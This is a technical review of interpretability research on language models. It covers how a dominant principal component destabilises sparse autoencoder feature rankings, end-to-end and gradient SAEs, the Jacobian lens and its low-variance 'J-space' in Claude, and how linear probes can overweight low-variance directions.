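Delisle and Tan found that PC1 also distorts rankings by causal effect. They set each SAE feature to zero and ranked the features by how much this increased the model's loss. They trained more SAEs on the same data from different random starting points, and counted a feature as recurring if another run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 top-ranked features did not recur, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

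This is because an SAE can rebuild PC1 in many ways. Suppose PC1 is the first coordinate and the activation is (12, 0, 0). One feature along PC1 with a coefficient of 12 rebuilds it exactly. The features (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), with coefficients of 10 each, also rebuild it exactly, because the 8 and −8 they add to the second coordinate cancel. Another training run might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). Their cosine similarity to the first pair is 0.36, so none of these features would count as recurring.

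Zeroing the feature (0.6, 0.8, 0) changes the rebuilt activation to (6, −8, 0). The squared error is 100, and 64 of it lies along the second coordinate, where the original activation was zero. Zeroing both features gives a squared error of 144, all along PC1. Part of the damage from zeroing one feature therefore comes from breaking a cancellation and doesn't reflect anything in the original activation.

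To check this explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature that lies outside PC1, one feature at a time. This reproduced 88–100% of the average damage in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models. Removing many features together can give quite different results. With 141 features in Qwen-2.5-7B, removing the parts along PC1 raised the loss by 6.1, while removing the parts outside it raised the loss by only 0.7. But in a similar test on GPT-2, removing the parts outside PC1 still did more damage.

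An L1 penalty should discourage features that cancel, because the pair in the example needs coefficients that sum to 20, while the single feature needs only 12. Adding the penalty to the GPT-2 SAE raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred between runs from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. The number of features partly aligned with PC1 rose from about 65 to 1,300, rather than one feature along PC1 replacing them, but most of them now recurred between runs.

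The choice of ablation also affects how many of the top features recur. Delisle and Tan also ranked features by the effect of replacing their nonzero values with other nonzero values of the same feature, instead of with zero. With this ranking, 83% of the top 50 recurred in GPT-2, but only 27.5% did in Pythia-1.4B. Leaving the first token out of the loss also raised the share that recurred in GPT-2, from 5.5% to 70%. Much of the instability in GPT-2 therefore comes from zeroing features that matter mainly at the first token.

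### Training without PC1

Delisle and Tan's remedy, called bypass, is to subtract the PC1 component from each activation and train the SAE on what remains. When they put the SAE's output into the model, they add the exact PC1 component back, so the model still receives its large constant. The table shows the unexplained variance and the share of the top 50 features that recurred:

| | PC1's share of variance | Total error | Error outside PC1 | Error outside PC1, bypass | Top 50 recurring | Top 50 recurring, bypass |
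|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 21.8% | 6% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 13.7% | 5.5% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 24.3% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 20.6% | 87% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 21.5% | 92% | 94.5% |

Bypass greatly improves recurrence wherever PC1 dominates, but it greatly improves reconstruction only in Qwen-2.5-7B. Replacing that model's activations with the SAE's output raised the loss by 0.115 with the standard SAE and 0.065 with bypass, a reduction of 44%. The reduction was at most 11% in the other models. The gain probably comes from freeing features for other uses. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B, GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B used about 63 of their 64 active features for directions partly aligned with PC1.

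Researchers can also keep an existing SAE and exclude features partly aligned with PC1 from the ranking. This removed 1–4% of the features, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recurred. In GPT-2, zeroing one of these features did about a seventh as much damage, on average, as zeroing one of the original top 50.

The new top features were nevertheless better for controlling the models. Delisle and Tan chose five features from each top 50 and tried to switch each model's preferred verb between "is" and "are" by copying those features' values from a sentence with a different subject. With the original top 50, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. With the new top 50, it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, where the original ranking was already stable, it worked in about 65% of cases with either set.

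The problem is also mild in some layers and in many published SAEs. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 features recur without bypass. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the error outside PC1 is typically only 1.02 to 1.05 times the total error. OpenAI's SAEs normalize each token's activation first, and measuring one of them on the original activations instead raises its ratio from 1.03 to 10.9. For Qwen Scope, the ratio is typically about 99, but leaving out the 0.8% of activations with the most extreme norms lowers it to about 1.03.

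Removing PC1 doesn't make SAEs reproducible in general. Across models, between 44% and 68% of all features recur with bypass, about the same as without it.

### Training on the effect on the output

Researchers can change what the SAE learns to preserve instead of correcting for one large direction. Braun and colleagues did this with what they call an end-to-end SAE. They replaced a model's activation with the SAE's output, ran the remaining layers, and trained the SAE to minimize the KL divergence between the new predictions and the original ones. They kept the L1 penalty but dropped the squared error.

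Such an SAE could preserve the predictions by sending different activations through the later layers. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a second version that also minimizes the squared error in those layers. These are the results for three SAEs on layer 6 of GPT-2 small:

| | Active features per token | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 0.144 |
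| End-to-end, with later layers | 36.8 | 0.125 |

With the same number of active features, both end-to-end SAEs increased the model's loss less than 45% as much as the standard SAE did. Squared error is therefore a poor proxy for effect on the model when an SAE can use only a few features. The end-to-end SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

The pure version did use different routes. Its activations in later layers were much further from the originals, and its features differed from one training run to another. The version that included later layers avoided both problems.

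Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, proposed a smaller modification, the gradient SAE. They first showed why squared error is a weak guide to effect. In the models they tested, the size of a random change to a layer's output correlated only weakly with the resulting change in loss, and the effect could vary by up to a factor of 1,000 depending on the change's direction. Multiplying the change by the gradient of the loss predicted the effect better, especially for small changes.

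A gradient SAE still minimizes squared error, but it chooses its k active features differently. A standard TopK SAE keeps the features with the largest zⱼ. A gradient SAE keeps those with the largest

zⱼ(1 + β·|dⱼ·∇L|),

where ∇L is the gradient of the model's loss and β is a large constant. The product of zⱼ and the gradient term estimates how much the loss would change if the feature were zero.

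In GPT-2 small, this slightly reduced the damage from replacing activations with the SAE's output. The difference was larger when Olmo and colleagues steered the model by pushing activations along a feature's direction. The probability of the tokens that the feature points towards then rose, on average, by more than five times as much as with TopK. The most effective features in the two SAEs had similar effects, but the gradient SAE did better because it had fewer features with no effect.

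End-to-end training doesn't seem to have the same benefit. Daniel (2024) pushed GPT-2 small's activations fixed distances along the features of Braun and colleagues' three types of SAE, each with about 30 active features per token. The standard SAE's features affected the predictions most, and the pure end-to-end SAE's affected them least. The version that included later layers was in between, and its gap with the standard SAE shrank with longer pushes.

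These results are compatible if we distinguish reliance from sensitivity. Braun and colleagues measured reliance, or how well a set of features preserves the output on ordinary text. Daniel measured sensitivity, or how much the output responds to a push of fixed size along one feature at a time. An SAE can preserve the output well without having especially sensitive directions. Daniel suggests a less favorable explanation, that pure end-to-end SAEs match the output by using parts of the space where real activations rarely lie.

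### What SAEs leave out

The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct contains more than noise. Delisle and Tan cite work by Joshua Engels and colleagues showing that a linear function of the activation can predict much of this error. Braun and colleagues cite Samuel Marks and colleagues, who found that a significant share of some causal effects passed through the part that the SAE leaves out.

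Wes Gurnee had also found that replacing an activation with an SAE's reconstruction changes GPT-2's predictions much more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. A random direction is an unfair baseline for judging whether SAE errors are unusually harmful, since it lies mostly along directions in which activations hardly vary. Daniel instead used random directions drawn to match the variances and correlations of real activations. In layer 6, these changed the predictions about as much as the SAE's errors did, though the result differed in some other layers.

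The same experiment supports variance as a rough guide. Pushes that followed the normal variation of GPT-2's activations changed its predictions much more than equally long pushes in ordinary random directions, so GPT-2 is, on average, more sensitive along directions with more variance. Some individual directions could still have little variance and a large effect.

There is less evidence about weakly active features. Olmo and colleagues argue that standard training neglects features that have small activations but strongly influence the output. We would expect this from squared error, and TopK also discards a weak feature whenever k others are larger. However, the steering results support the claim only indirectly. The experiments pushed every feature by the same amount, so they don't show that the gradient SAE recovered features that are normally weak.

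### Predicting behavior from features

People who explain or steer a model with SAE features often assume that the features' separate effects add up. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested this by removing the 16 most active features on each prompt in many combinations and measuring a behavior each time, such as how strongly the model preferred the correct verb. They fitted one effect per feature to some of the combinations, then added up those effects to predict the behavior for the other combinations.

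Across three models and six behaviors, the sums typically left between 1.5% and 8% of the variation in behavior unexplained. Adding an effect for each pair of features improved the predictions in all 18 cases. Sums worked less well for steering. With 16 steering features in Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the combinations was 0.59, and adding pair effects raised it to 0.78.

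Ma and colleagues then compared six SAEs trained on the same site in Gemma-3 1B to test whether better reconstruction went with better predictions. They measured how often the sum predicted the wrong direction of change and how far its choice of the best combination fell short. Across three behaviors, reconstruction error had correlations of −0.11 to −0.01 with the first measure and 0.01 to 0.03 with the second, so SAEs that rebuilt activations more accurately were no better for predicting how their features would affect behavior. The share of variation that the sums left unexplained had correlations of 0.20 to 0.43 with the two measures, but some relationship is expected because all three come from errors in the same predictions.

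The study selected features by activation size and left everything else in place, including the part of the activation that the SAE missed. Its results therefore apply to the most active features and don't show whether weaker features, or what the SAE missed, have equally predictable effects.

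## Low-variance directions with large effects

Squared error gives little weight to directions along which activations hardly vary. How much this matters depends on whether trained models use such directions for anything important. The most detailed evidence that they do comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues argue that Claude reasons with and can report on only a small part of what its activations contain. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes this part as smaller in magnitude than other representations but causally involved in multi-step reasoning.

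### The Jacobian lens

The method is meant to find directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. The Jacobian describes how a small change to the residual stream at one layer and position changes the final layer's stream at the same position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues average these Jacobians over positions and 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens to get one matrix J per layer. They then multiply J by the unembedding matrix W, which turns final activations into logits. Each row of the product WJ is the J-lens vector for one token in the vocabulary. Adding a small positive multiple of the "spider" vector to the residual stream raises the logit of "spider" in an average context.

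One can read an activation with the same matrix by multiplying the activation by J, normalizing the result and applying W to get a score for every token. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the top tokens in Claude Sonnet 4.5's middle layers include "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has coordinates, so weighted sums of J-lens vectors can reach every activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time, usually up to 25, with no negative weights. The J-space is the set of points these sums can reach. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in that set, and the remainder is everything else. A search algorithm finds the nearest point approximately. Between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model, where the readouts make sense, about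 25 J-lens vectors are active at a typical position. Together they explain at most 10% of the activation's variance beyond what the same number of random vectors would explain.

### Splitting a concept vector in two

Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each concept without using the lens. They recorded the activation just before Claude answered "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. To test which part of each vector matters, they split it into a J-space component, made from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component held a median of only 6–7% of the variance, which here means the vector's squared length. If the two parts are perpendicular, the remainder is about 3.8 times as long as the J-space component.

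In the first test, Claude had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers replaced the vector for its choice with the vector for another item, and counted the swap as a success if the new item reached the top five outputs. They then repeated the test by swapping each part of the vector separately, after rescaling all the changes to the same size.

The second test used 90 questions with an unstated intermediate, such as a country the model has to infer before answering. The vector for each intermediate was the average activation over prompts that implied it in different ways, minus the average over all intermediates. A swap succeeded if the model's top answer became the correct one for the new intermediate.

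| | J-space share of variance | J-lens vectors | J-space component | Remainder | Remainder, with J-space clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item | 6–7% | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step questions | 10–15% | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The last column controls for indirect effects. Changing the remainder could lead later layers to write the new concept into the J-space, which would then change the answer. Gurnee and colleagues blocked this route by holding the concept's J-lens coordinates at their original values at every position and layer, and most of the remainder's effect disappeared.

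This shows that the remainder affects these answers mainly through the J-space, but if the remainder causes the J-space to change, the model depends on both. The clamp also keeps the original concept active, so the 6% measures how often the remainder can change the answer while that concept is still active, not how much information the remainder holds.

### Effects at natural size

The naming test gives the J-space component and the remainder the same length, so it compares their effects per unit of change. In an ordinary activation, the remainder is 3.8 times as long, which could make up for a smaller effect per unit. For small changes, the J-space component would have the larger effect there only if the output were more than 3.8 times as sensitive to it as to the remainder. The success rates of 59% and 5% don't measure relative sensitivity, because a trial succeeds only if the new word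 crosses a threshold.

Another experiment partly answers this objection. The researchers told Claude that a thought might have been injected into its activations and asked what it noticed. While Claude read the question, they added either the J-space component of a concept vector or the remainder, at a range of strengths. At its best strength, the J-space component produced correct reports nearly as often as the J-lens vectors themselves. The remainder produced few, even at strengths several times larger. That range covers much, and perhaps all, of the 3.8-fold difference in length.

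Swapping coordinates is closer to natural conditions. If an activation has a component of 3 along "spider" and 0 along "ant", the swap makes them 0 and 3, so the size of the change depends on the activation. Gurnee and colleagues used such swaps to replace one country, month, animal or number with another in prompts that asked various questions about it. The answer changed as intended in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength. Without doubling, the swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with numbers.

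Within the J-space, swaps worked best for concepts whose J-lens vectors were already closely aligned with the activation, and most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present. A component's size can therefore predict how much it will affect a particular answer, even when the component is small compared with the whole activation.

The researchers also used ablation to test the J-space at its natural size. At each position, over a band of layers, they removed the activation's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors. They excluded vectors for any of the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that they wouldn't simply delete the answer. Removing these components over the widest band of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to near zero. Performance on analogies, summaries, translation, trivia recall and sonnet writing fell well below that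 of an unablated Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

But the same ablation barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, grammar judgments or finding an answer in a passage. Most predictions of ordinary text also changed much less than answers to two-step questions. The ablation harmed performance on mathematics problems much less when Claude wrote out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

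Removing ten very active directions changes an activation more than removing ten random ones, so a fair control has to match the size of the change. One experiment with such a control used 63 sentences that implied something without naming it, such as one that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. Claude had to name the implied country in one task and a different country in the other. Removing the J-lens vector for "France" in early workspace layers (38% to 54% of the way through the model) left the first task almost unchanged but made Claude about five times as likely to wrongly name France in the second. An equally large change along another country's vector had a much smaller effect.

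A direction can also have low variance because the model uses it rarely, even if it activates strongly each time. Suppose a feature has the value 10 on 1% of tokens and 0 elsewhere. Its variance is 0.99, about the same as that of a feature that alternates between 1 and −1 on every token. Gurnee and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features aligned with the J-space activated more strongly than average but, in the second half of the workspace layers, less often. Rarity may explain some of these features' low variance over a large collection of text, but it can't explain why the J-space component is also a small part of a single concept vector.

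The high-variance remainder is still important for much of text production, although the smaller J-space is especially important for reporting and combining concepts. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, Claude named the wrong language and gave an author who wrote in French rather than Spanish, but it continued a Spanish passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, it broke lines at about the right width even after a swap had changed the character count in its J-space. The researchers also traced the influences behind an arithmetic answer and found that most of the influence on the output passed through the remainder.

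### How the lens selects directions

The tests of verbal reports are partly circular, because Gurnee and colleagues chose J-lens vectors for their average effect on words, then found that these vectors had a large effect on words. A direction could also change the model's output greatly without promoting the word counted in the experiment. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* separates the effect on a concept from the effect on the whole output. For a small change δ to the activation, the effect on a concept is rᵀFJδ, where r marks the tokens that name the concept, J is the Jacobian of the logits and F converts changes in logits into changes in probability. This effect can be zero even when the overall KL divergence is large, if the probability moves between other words. Measuring the KL divergence from removing each part of the activation at its natural size would show more directly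 how much the whole output depends on that part.

The two-step questions are less circular because the swapped intermediate concept and the answer are different words. But the vector for "France" might still contain some of "Paris". To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that later layers use the intermediate concept to compute the answer.

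Nor does the lens find every direction with a large effect. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the average response to a push along a unit vector v has length

‖Jv‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v).

Here a is the average size of the response in individual cases. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the response is across later token positions (ρ_τ) and across contexts (ρ_c). If a push changes one final coordinate by 3 in half of all contexts and by −3 in the other half, then a is 3 but ρ_c is 0, so the average response is 0. The lens therefore misses this direction even though the direction matters in every context.

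This formula doesn't include activation variance. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected by averaging Jacobians may explain arbitrarily little or much of the variance. The low share in Claude therefore doesn't follow from how the lens works, and the researchers had to measure it. The method also doesn't establish that low variance makes a direction important.

J-lens vectors can also steer open models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested 19 models with between 410 million and 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, pushing the activations along a word's vector halfway through the model made that word the top prediction for 92–100% of the words tested. The effects on other words also tended to follow the first-order prediction, with an average rank correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.01–0.04 when the words were shuffled. The experiment set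 the size of each push, so the results don't show how much ordinary activations along these vectors contribute to a model's predictions.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extended the method to concepts that take several tokens to write. It used pairs of fill-in-the-blank prompts that shared a relation but needed different concepts. Swapping one concept for the other with vectors based on the J-lens promoted the new answer in 28–61% of trials across five models. In every model, replacing the old concept gave more clean swaps than only adding the new one, which suggests that the old concept's component was affecting the answer.

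Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose commentary appears alongside that of Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, replicated some of the results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He found the evidence for intermediate concepts convincing but regards the J-lens vectors as noisy approximations, so removing one may leave part of its concept in place and damage something unrelated. On some prompts, swapping Qwen's answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the two were less clearly separated than in Claude.

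An online post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, found that the older logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix directly to earlier layers, gave better readouts than the J-lens in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This is evidence that the J-lens may not read small models well, but it doesn't test whether a low-variance component affects behavior. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting Claude's next token through most of the network, although ablating the J-lens vectors had about twice the effect on two-step questions.

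### Keeping only the high-variance directions

The Jacobian lens selects directions by their effects, and those directions happen to have little variance. Salfati selected directions by variance instead. In GPT-2, the first 8 of 768 principal components hold about 95% of the variance, but keeping only those 8 raises perplexity from 47 to 3,441. The model can't predict text well without the other 760.

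The average variance of the first eight components is about 1,800 times that of the rest. A compression method that kept 95% of the variance would therefore look very accurate by squared error but leave the model nearly useless, increasing its loss by about 4.3.

But the experiment doesn't show that the first eight directions are unimportant, because it never removes them. It also removes 760 directions at once, so the damage could come from a few of them or from many small losses that add up. Suppose an output is the sum of 101 independent activations, one with variance 95 and the rest with variance 0.05 each. Dropping the 100 small ones removes 5% of the output variance, even though each is as unimportant as we would expect from its size. A language model may be very sensitive to such an accumulated error.

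Removing the first eight components, which have the most variance, and keeping the other 760 would distinguish between these possibilities. If perplexity rose only slightly, the model would hardly depend on those eight. If it rose sharply, both groups would be necessary. Experimenters should also remove eight low-variance components at a time, to compare equal numbers of components.

Whether the replacement value is zero or the average would matter here too. In GPT-2, a massive activation at the first token can dominate PC1, so the first few components may mostly describe how that token differs from all the others and hold little of the information needed to predict ordinary words.

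### Why important features can have little variance

Training can give equally useful features very different variances. Andrew Lampinen, Stephanie Chan and Katherine Hermann (2024) tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained networks to compute several features of artificial inputs and output each one separately. Some features were easy, such as a property that a weighted sum of the inputs can reveal, while others required more complex combinations of the inputs, such as whether an odd number of them were on.

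The networks learned the easy and hard features equally well, and the task required both. Even so, the easy features usually accounted for much more of the variance in the hidden activations. Features the networks learned earlier also tended to account for more variance than those they learned later. Someone who looked only at the leading principal components could conclude that the networks mostly computed the easy features.

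These experiments isolate the problem well because the researchers chose the features and knew that the network needed each of them. In a language model, we rarely know the full list of features or how much each one should matter. The results show that training can produce this mismatch, but the networks and tasks were much simpler than those in language modeling, so we can't infer how large the mismatch is in Claude or GPT-2.

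A feature that the network learns late doesn't need a large variance to be useful, because later layers can compensate for a smaller activation with larger weights. If an easy feature grows early in training and nothing causes it to shrink, it can keep its large share of the variance after the network has learned to use a harder feature.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Alessandro Stolfo, Ben Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies neurons in the last layers that write mostly along directions to which the unembedding matrix is insensitive. Moving a final activation along these directions barely changes any logit directly. The neurons still make the model more or less confident, because they change the norm of the residual stream and therefore the divisor in the final normalization.

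For example, suppose the part of the final activation that determines the logits has norm 10, and a neuron adds 7.5 in a perpendicular direction that the unembedding matrix ignores. The total norm rises to 12.5, so after normalization the useful part is 80% of the size it would have been without the neuron. If only two words are possible and their logits would have differed by 2, they now differ by 1.6, and the probability of the more likely word falls from 88% to 83%, though it still ranks first.

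Such neurons show that ranking directions by their direct effect on words can miss a real effect. They aren't a simple example of a small activation with a large effect, because they have unusually large weights and work by changing the overall norm. The Jacobian lens has the same weakness as such a ranking, since J describes the final residual stream before the last normalization. In the last layer, a direction that only changes the normalization's divisor would have almost no component along any J-lens vector, and a split like the one in Claude would assign it to the remainder.

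### Damping and interference

Experiments also give reason to expect most low-variance directions to have little effect. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) pushed GPT-2's activations away from values that occur on real text. Small pushes in random directions usually changed later activations and outputs very little, but beyond some distance the changes grew quickly. They called the regions of little change activation plateaus. Pushes towards another real activation had an effect at shorter distances than random pushes did, so GPT-2 damped some changes more than others.

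KL divergence grows with the square of a small push, so its curve starts out flat even in a network that doesn't damp small changes. A better test for damping is to measure how far a later activation moves. Without damping, that distance should grow in proportion to the push. If it grows more slowly at first and then jumps, the network is suppressing small changes.

Gurnee and colleagues made such a measurement in Claude by replacing a country's input embedding, the vector that represents the word at the first layer, with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In a sentence about a place someone wanted to visit, the mixture might be 80% one country and 20% another. They tested 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences and measured where the later activation lay on the line between the activations for the two unmixed embeddings.

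In the early layers, the activation changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed near one country until the mixture reached a threshold, then switched to the other. At the most ambiguous mixture, activations in the middle layers clustered near one country in some sentences and near the other in the rest. Small differences in the input had therefore almost disappeared, while differences large enough to cross the threshold changed the result completely.

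Suppressing small values can help a network by removing interference between features. Models appear to represent more features than the residual stream has coordinates, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. An active feature therefore produces a small component along the directions of inactive ones. In 4,096 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of about 1/64 in absolute value. If 100 unrelated features are active, each with size 1, their combined component along an inactive feature's direction is typically about 10/64, or 0.16.

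A later neuron that detects the inactive feature should respond to values closer to 1 but not to 0.16. A bias and a ReLU can do this by setting everything below a threshold to zero. Much of the small activity along a direction may therefore be noise that later layers have learned to discard. We can't tell from the measured component whether it came from the feature itself or from many other features.

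We, too, can be misleading, because a neuron's weights overlap somewhat with directions unrelated to its function, as Gurnee and colleagues point out. They therefore counted only overlaps larger than 99.9% of those with random directions. By this measure, J-lens vectors and the sparse autoencoder features most aligned with the J-space had unusually strong connections to neurons. In the workspace layers, the next feed-forward layer also amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but amplified the outputs of single neurons about as much as random directions.

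If damping and interference are common, most randomly chosen low-variance directions should have little effect at their natural size. The exceptions should be directions that later layers have learned to use, or that occasionally take values well above the noise. This prediction agrees with Daniel's finding that GPT-2 is, on average, more sensitive along directions with more variance.

Contrastive directions offer one way to test this. Researchers average activations over two sets of prompts that differ in some property, then subtract one average from the other. This removes much of the unrelated noise and leaves a difference of the size that the property normally produces. Gurnee and colleagues used this method in Claude Opus 4.5 on the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, where the first intermediate result is 21. They subtracted the average activation for prompts in which that result was 21 from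 the average for prompts in which it had a different value, and added the difference at a single layer.

About 71% of the way through the model, this changed the answer to the one the new value implied. The same kind of change had no effect at much earlier or later layers. Replacing the second intermediate, 42, worked best at about 79%, and replacing the final answer, 49, worked only in the last few layers. A change of natural size can therefore change the answer in one layer and have no effect in another, so averaging over all layers could hide a large effect in one of them.

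This test uses the whole contrastive direction, but the J-space component is only part of it. The split concept vectors are also differences between averages, so they test the prediction more directly. They show that a small part of a contrastive direction can produce most of that direction's effect on a particular answer, but not that this part is immune to damping. In the experiment with mixed countries, the J-space component switched from one country to the other over an even narrower range of mixtures than the rest of the activation did. Small changes to the input could leave that component almost unchanged, even though swapping one country for another in the J-space usually changed the answer.

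## Probes and the directions a network uses

To find where a network encodes a property, researchers usually train a probe, a simple model that predicts the property from activations. A probe can pick up directions with very little variance (quiet directions), which PCA would discard. But a quiet direction that helps a probe may have no effect on the network's output.

### What a probe measures

A linear probe predicts a property f from an activation a as

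f̂ = w·a + b,

where researchers fit the vector w and the constant b to labelled examples. If the property is a number, such as a year, they usually use least squares, which minimizes the squared error. For a yes-or-no property, they often use logistic regression, which turns w·a + b into a probability and makes the correct labels as probable as possible. The direction of w is the probe's direction.

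If a probe works on new examples, the activations contain the information, but the rest of the network may not use it. The toy network with weights 0.5, 2.2 and −0.4 gives the same output however far we move its activation along (4, 0, 5), because 0.5 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0. A probe could easily detect a property encoded along that direction, even though the property would have no effect on the output.

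Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed an early test of whether a model uses what a probe can read. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from BERT's activations, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until a new classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions:

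| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
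| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

With nothing removed, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, since it could see them in the input. Removing information about parts of speech lowered its accuracy far more than removing random directions did, so BERT relied on that information. The probe also identified phrase boundaries accurately, but removing information about them did not lower BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much BERT's accuracy fell. The result for grammatical relations is weaker evidence that BERT uses them, because the method removed 738 of its 768 dimensions and random removal lowered accuracy nearly as much.

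BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. It also seems to use them slightly when the word is masked, as in its training. In that setting, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

### Reading a property and changing it

Even if a network uses a property, the best direction for reading it may not be the best one for changing it. Suppose an activation is s·(1, 0) + r·(0.6, 0.8), where s encodes whether a statement is true and r encodes something unrelated. To read s without interference from r, a probe has to be perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8), so it points along (0.8, −0.6). But to change s alone, we have to move the activation along (1, 0). Moving it one unit along the probe's direction raises s by 1.25 but also lowers r by 0.75.

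*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) avoids this problem by using the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. If r is unrelated to truth, it cancels, and the difference points along (1, 0). To classify statements similar to the training data, Marks and Tegmark multiply this difference by the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix, which turns it towards (0.8, −0.6). In Llama 2 models, difference-in-means probes were about as accurate as logistic regression, and their directions had more effect on the output.

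*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) makes the same distinction. It uses the plain difference to trace causes and the corrected direction only to measure accuracy. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, the output was 26% more sensitive to difference-in-means directions than to linear probes' directions of the same length. This is one reason to restrict probes to directions that the output is sensitive to.

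*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) splits the gap between the effect a probe predicts and the effect of an intervention into two terms. The first arises when the intervention changes activations differently from how they normally vary with the probe's reading. The second arises when the size of the intervention and the model's sensitivity vary together across prompts. Adding the same vector on every prompt removes the second term but not the first.

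### Why a probe can favor quiet directions

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows that fitting a probe by least squares can give low-variance directions far too much weight. Its argument starts with the principal components of a dataset, which are uncorrelated, so we can work out the probe's weight on each one separately.

Let z be an activation's component along one PC and f the property, both with their averages subtracted. Ridge regression adds a penalty λw² to the squared error, so over n examples the weight w minimizes

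Σ(wz − f)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives Σz(wz − f) + λw = 0. Dividing by n and solving for w gives

w = cov/(σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance of z and f, and σ² is the variance along the PC. With λ = 0, this is ordinary least squares, and the weight is cov/σ².

Even if the PC has no real relation to the property, the covariance in a finite sample will typically be about σσ_f/√n by chance, where σ_f is the standard deviation of f. Without a penalty, the weight is then about σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ approaches zero. With a penalty, the denominator can't fall below λ/n, so the weight approaches zero along with the covariance.

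The table shows typical weights for unrelated PCs when n is 8,000, σ_f is 1 and λ is either 0 or 10,000:

| Standard deviation along the PC | Typical chance covariance | Weight, λ = 0 | Weight, λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.0050 |
| 0.01 | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |

Without a penalty, the probe gives the PC with the smallest standard deviation 1,000 times as much weight as the PC with the largest. Weight times standard deviation is 0.011 for all three PCs, so each changes the predictions by the same small amount. The predictions may therefore look reasonable even though the probe points almost entirely along noise.

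As the ridge penalty λ grows, each principal component's weight in the probe becomes proportional to its covariance with the property. Covariance is correlation times the two standard deviations, so if two components are equally correlated with the property, the one with more variance gets more weight. A high-variance component unrelated to the property still gets little weight.

### Learning a direction from interventions

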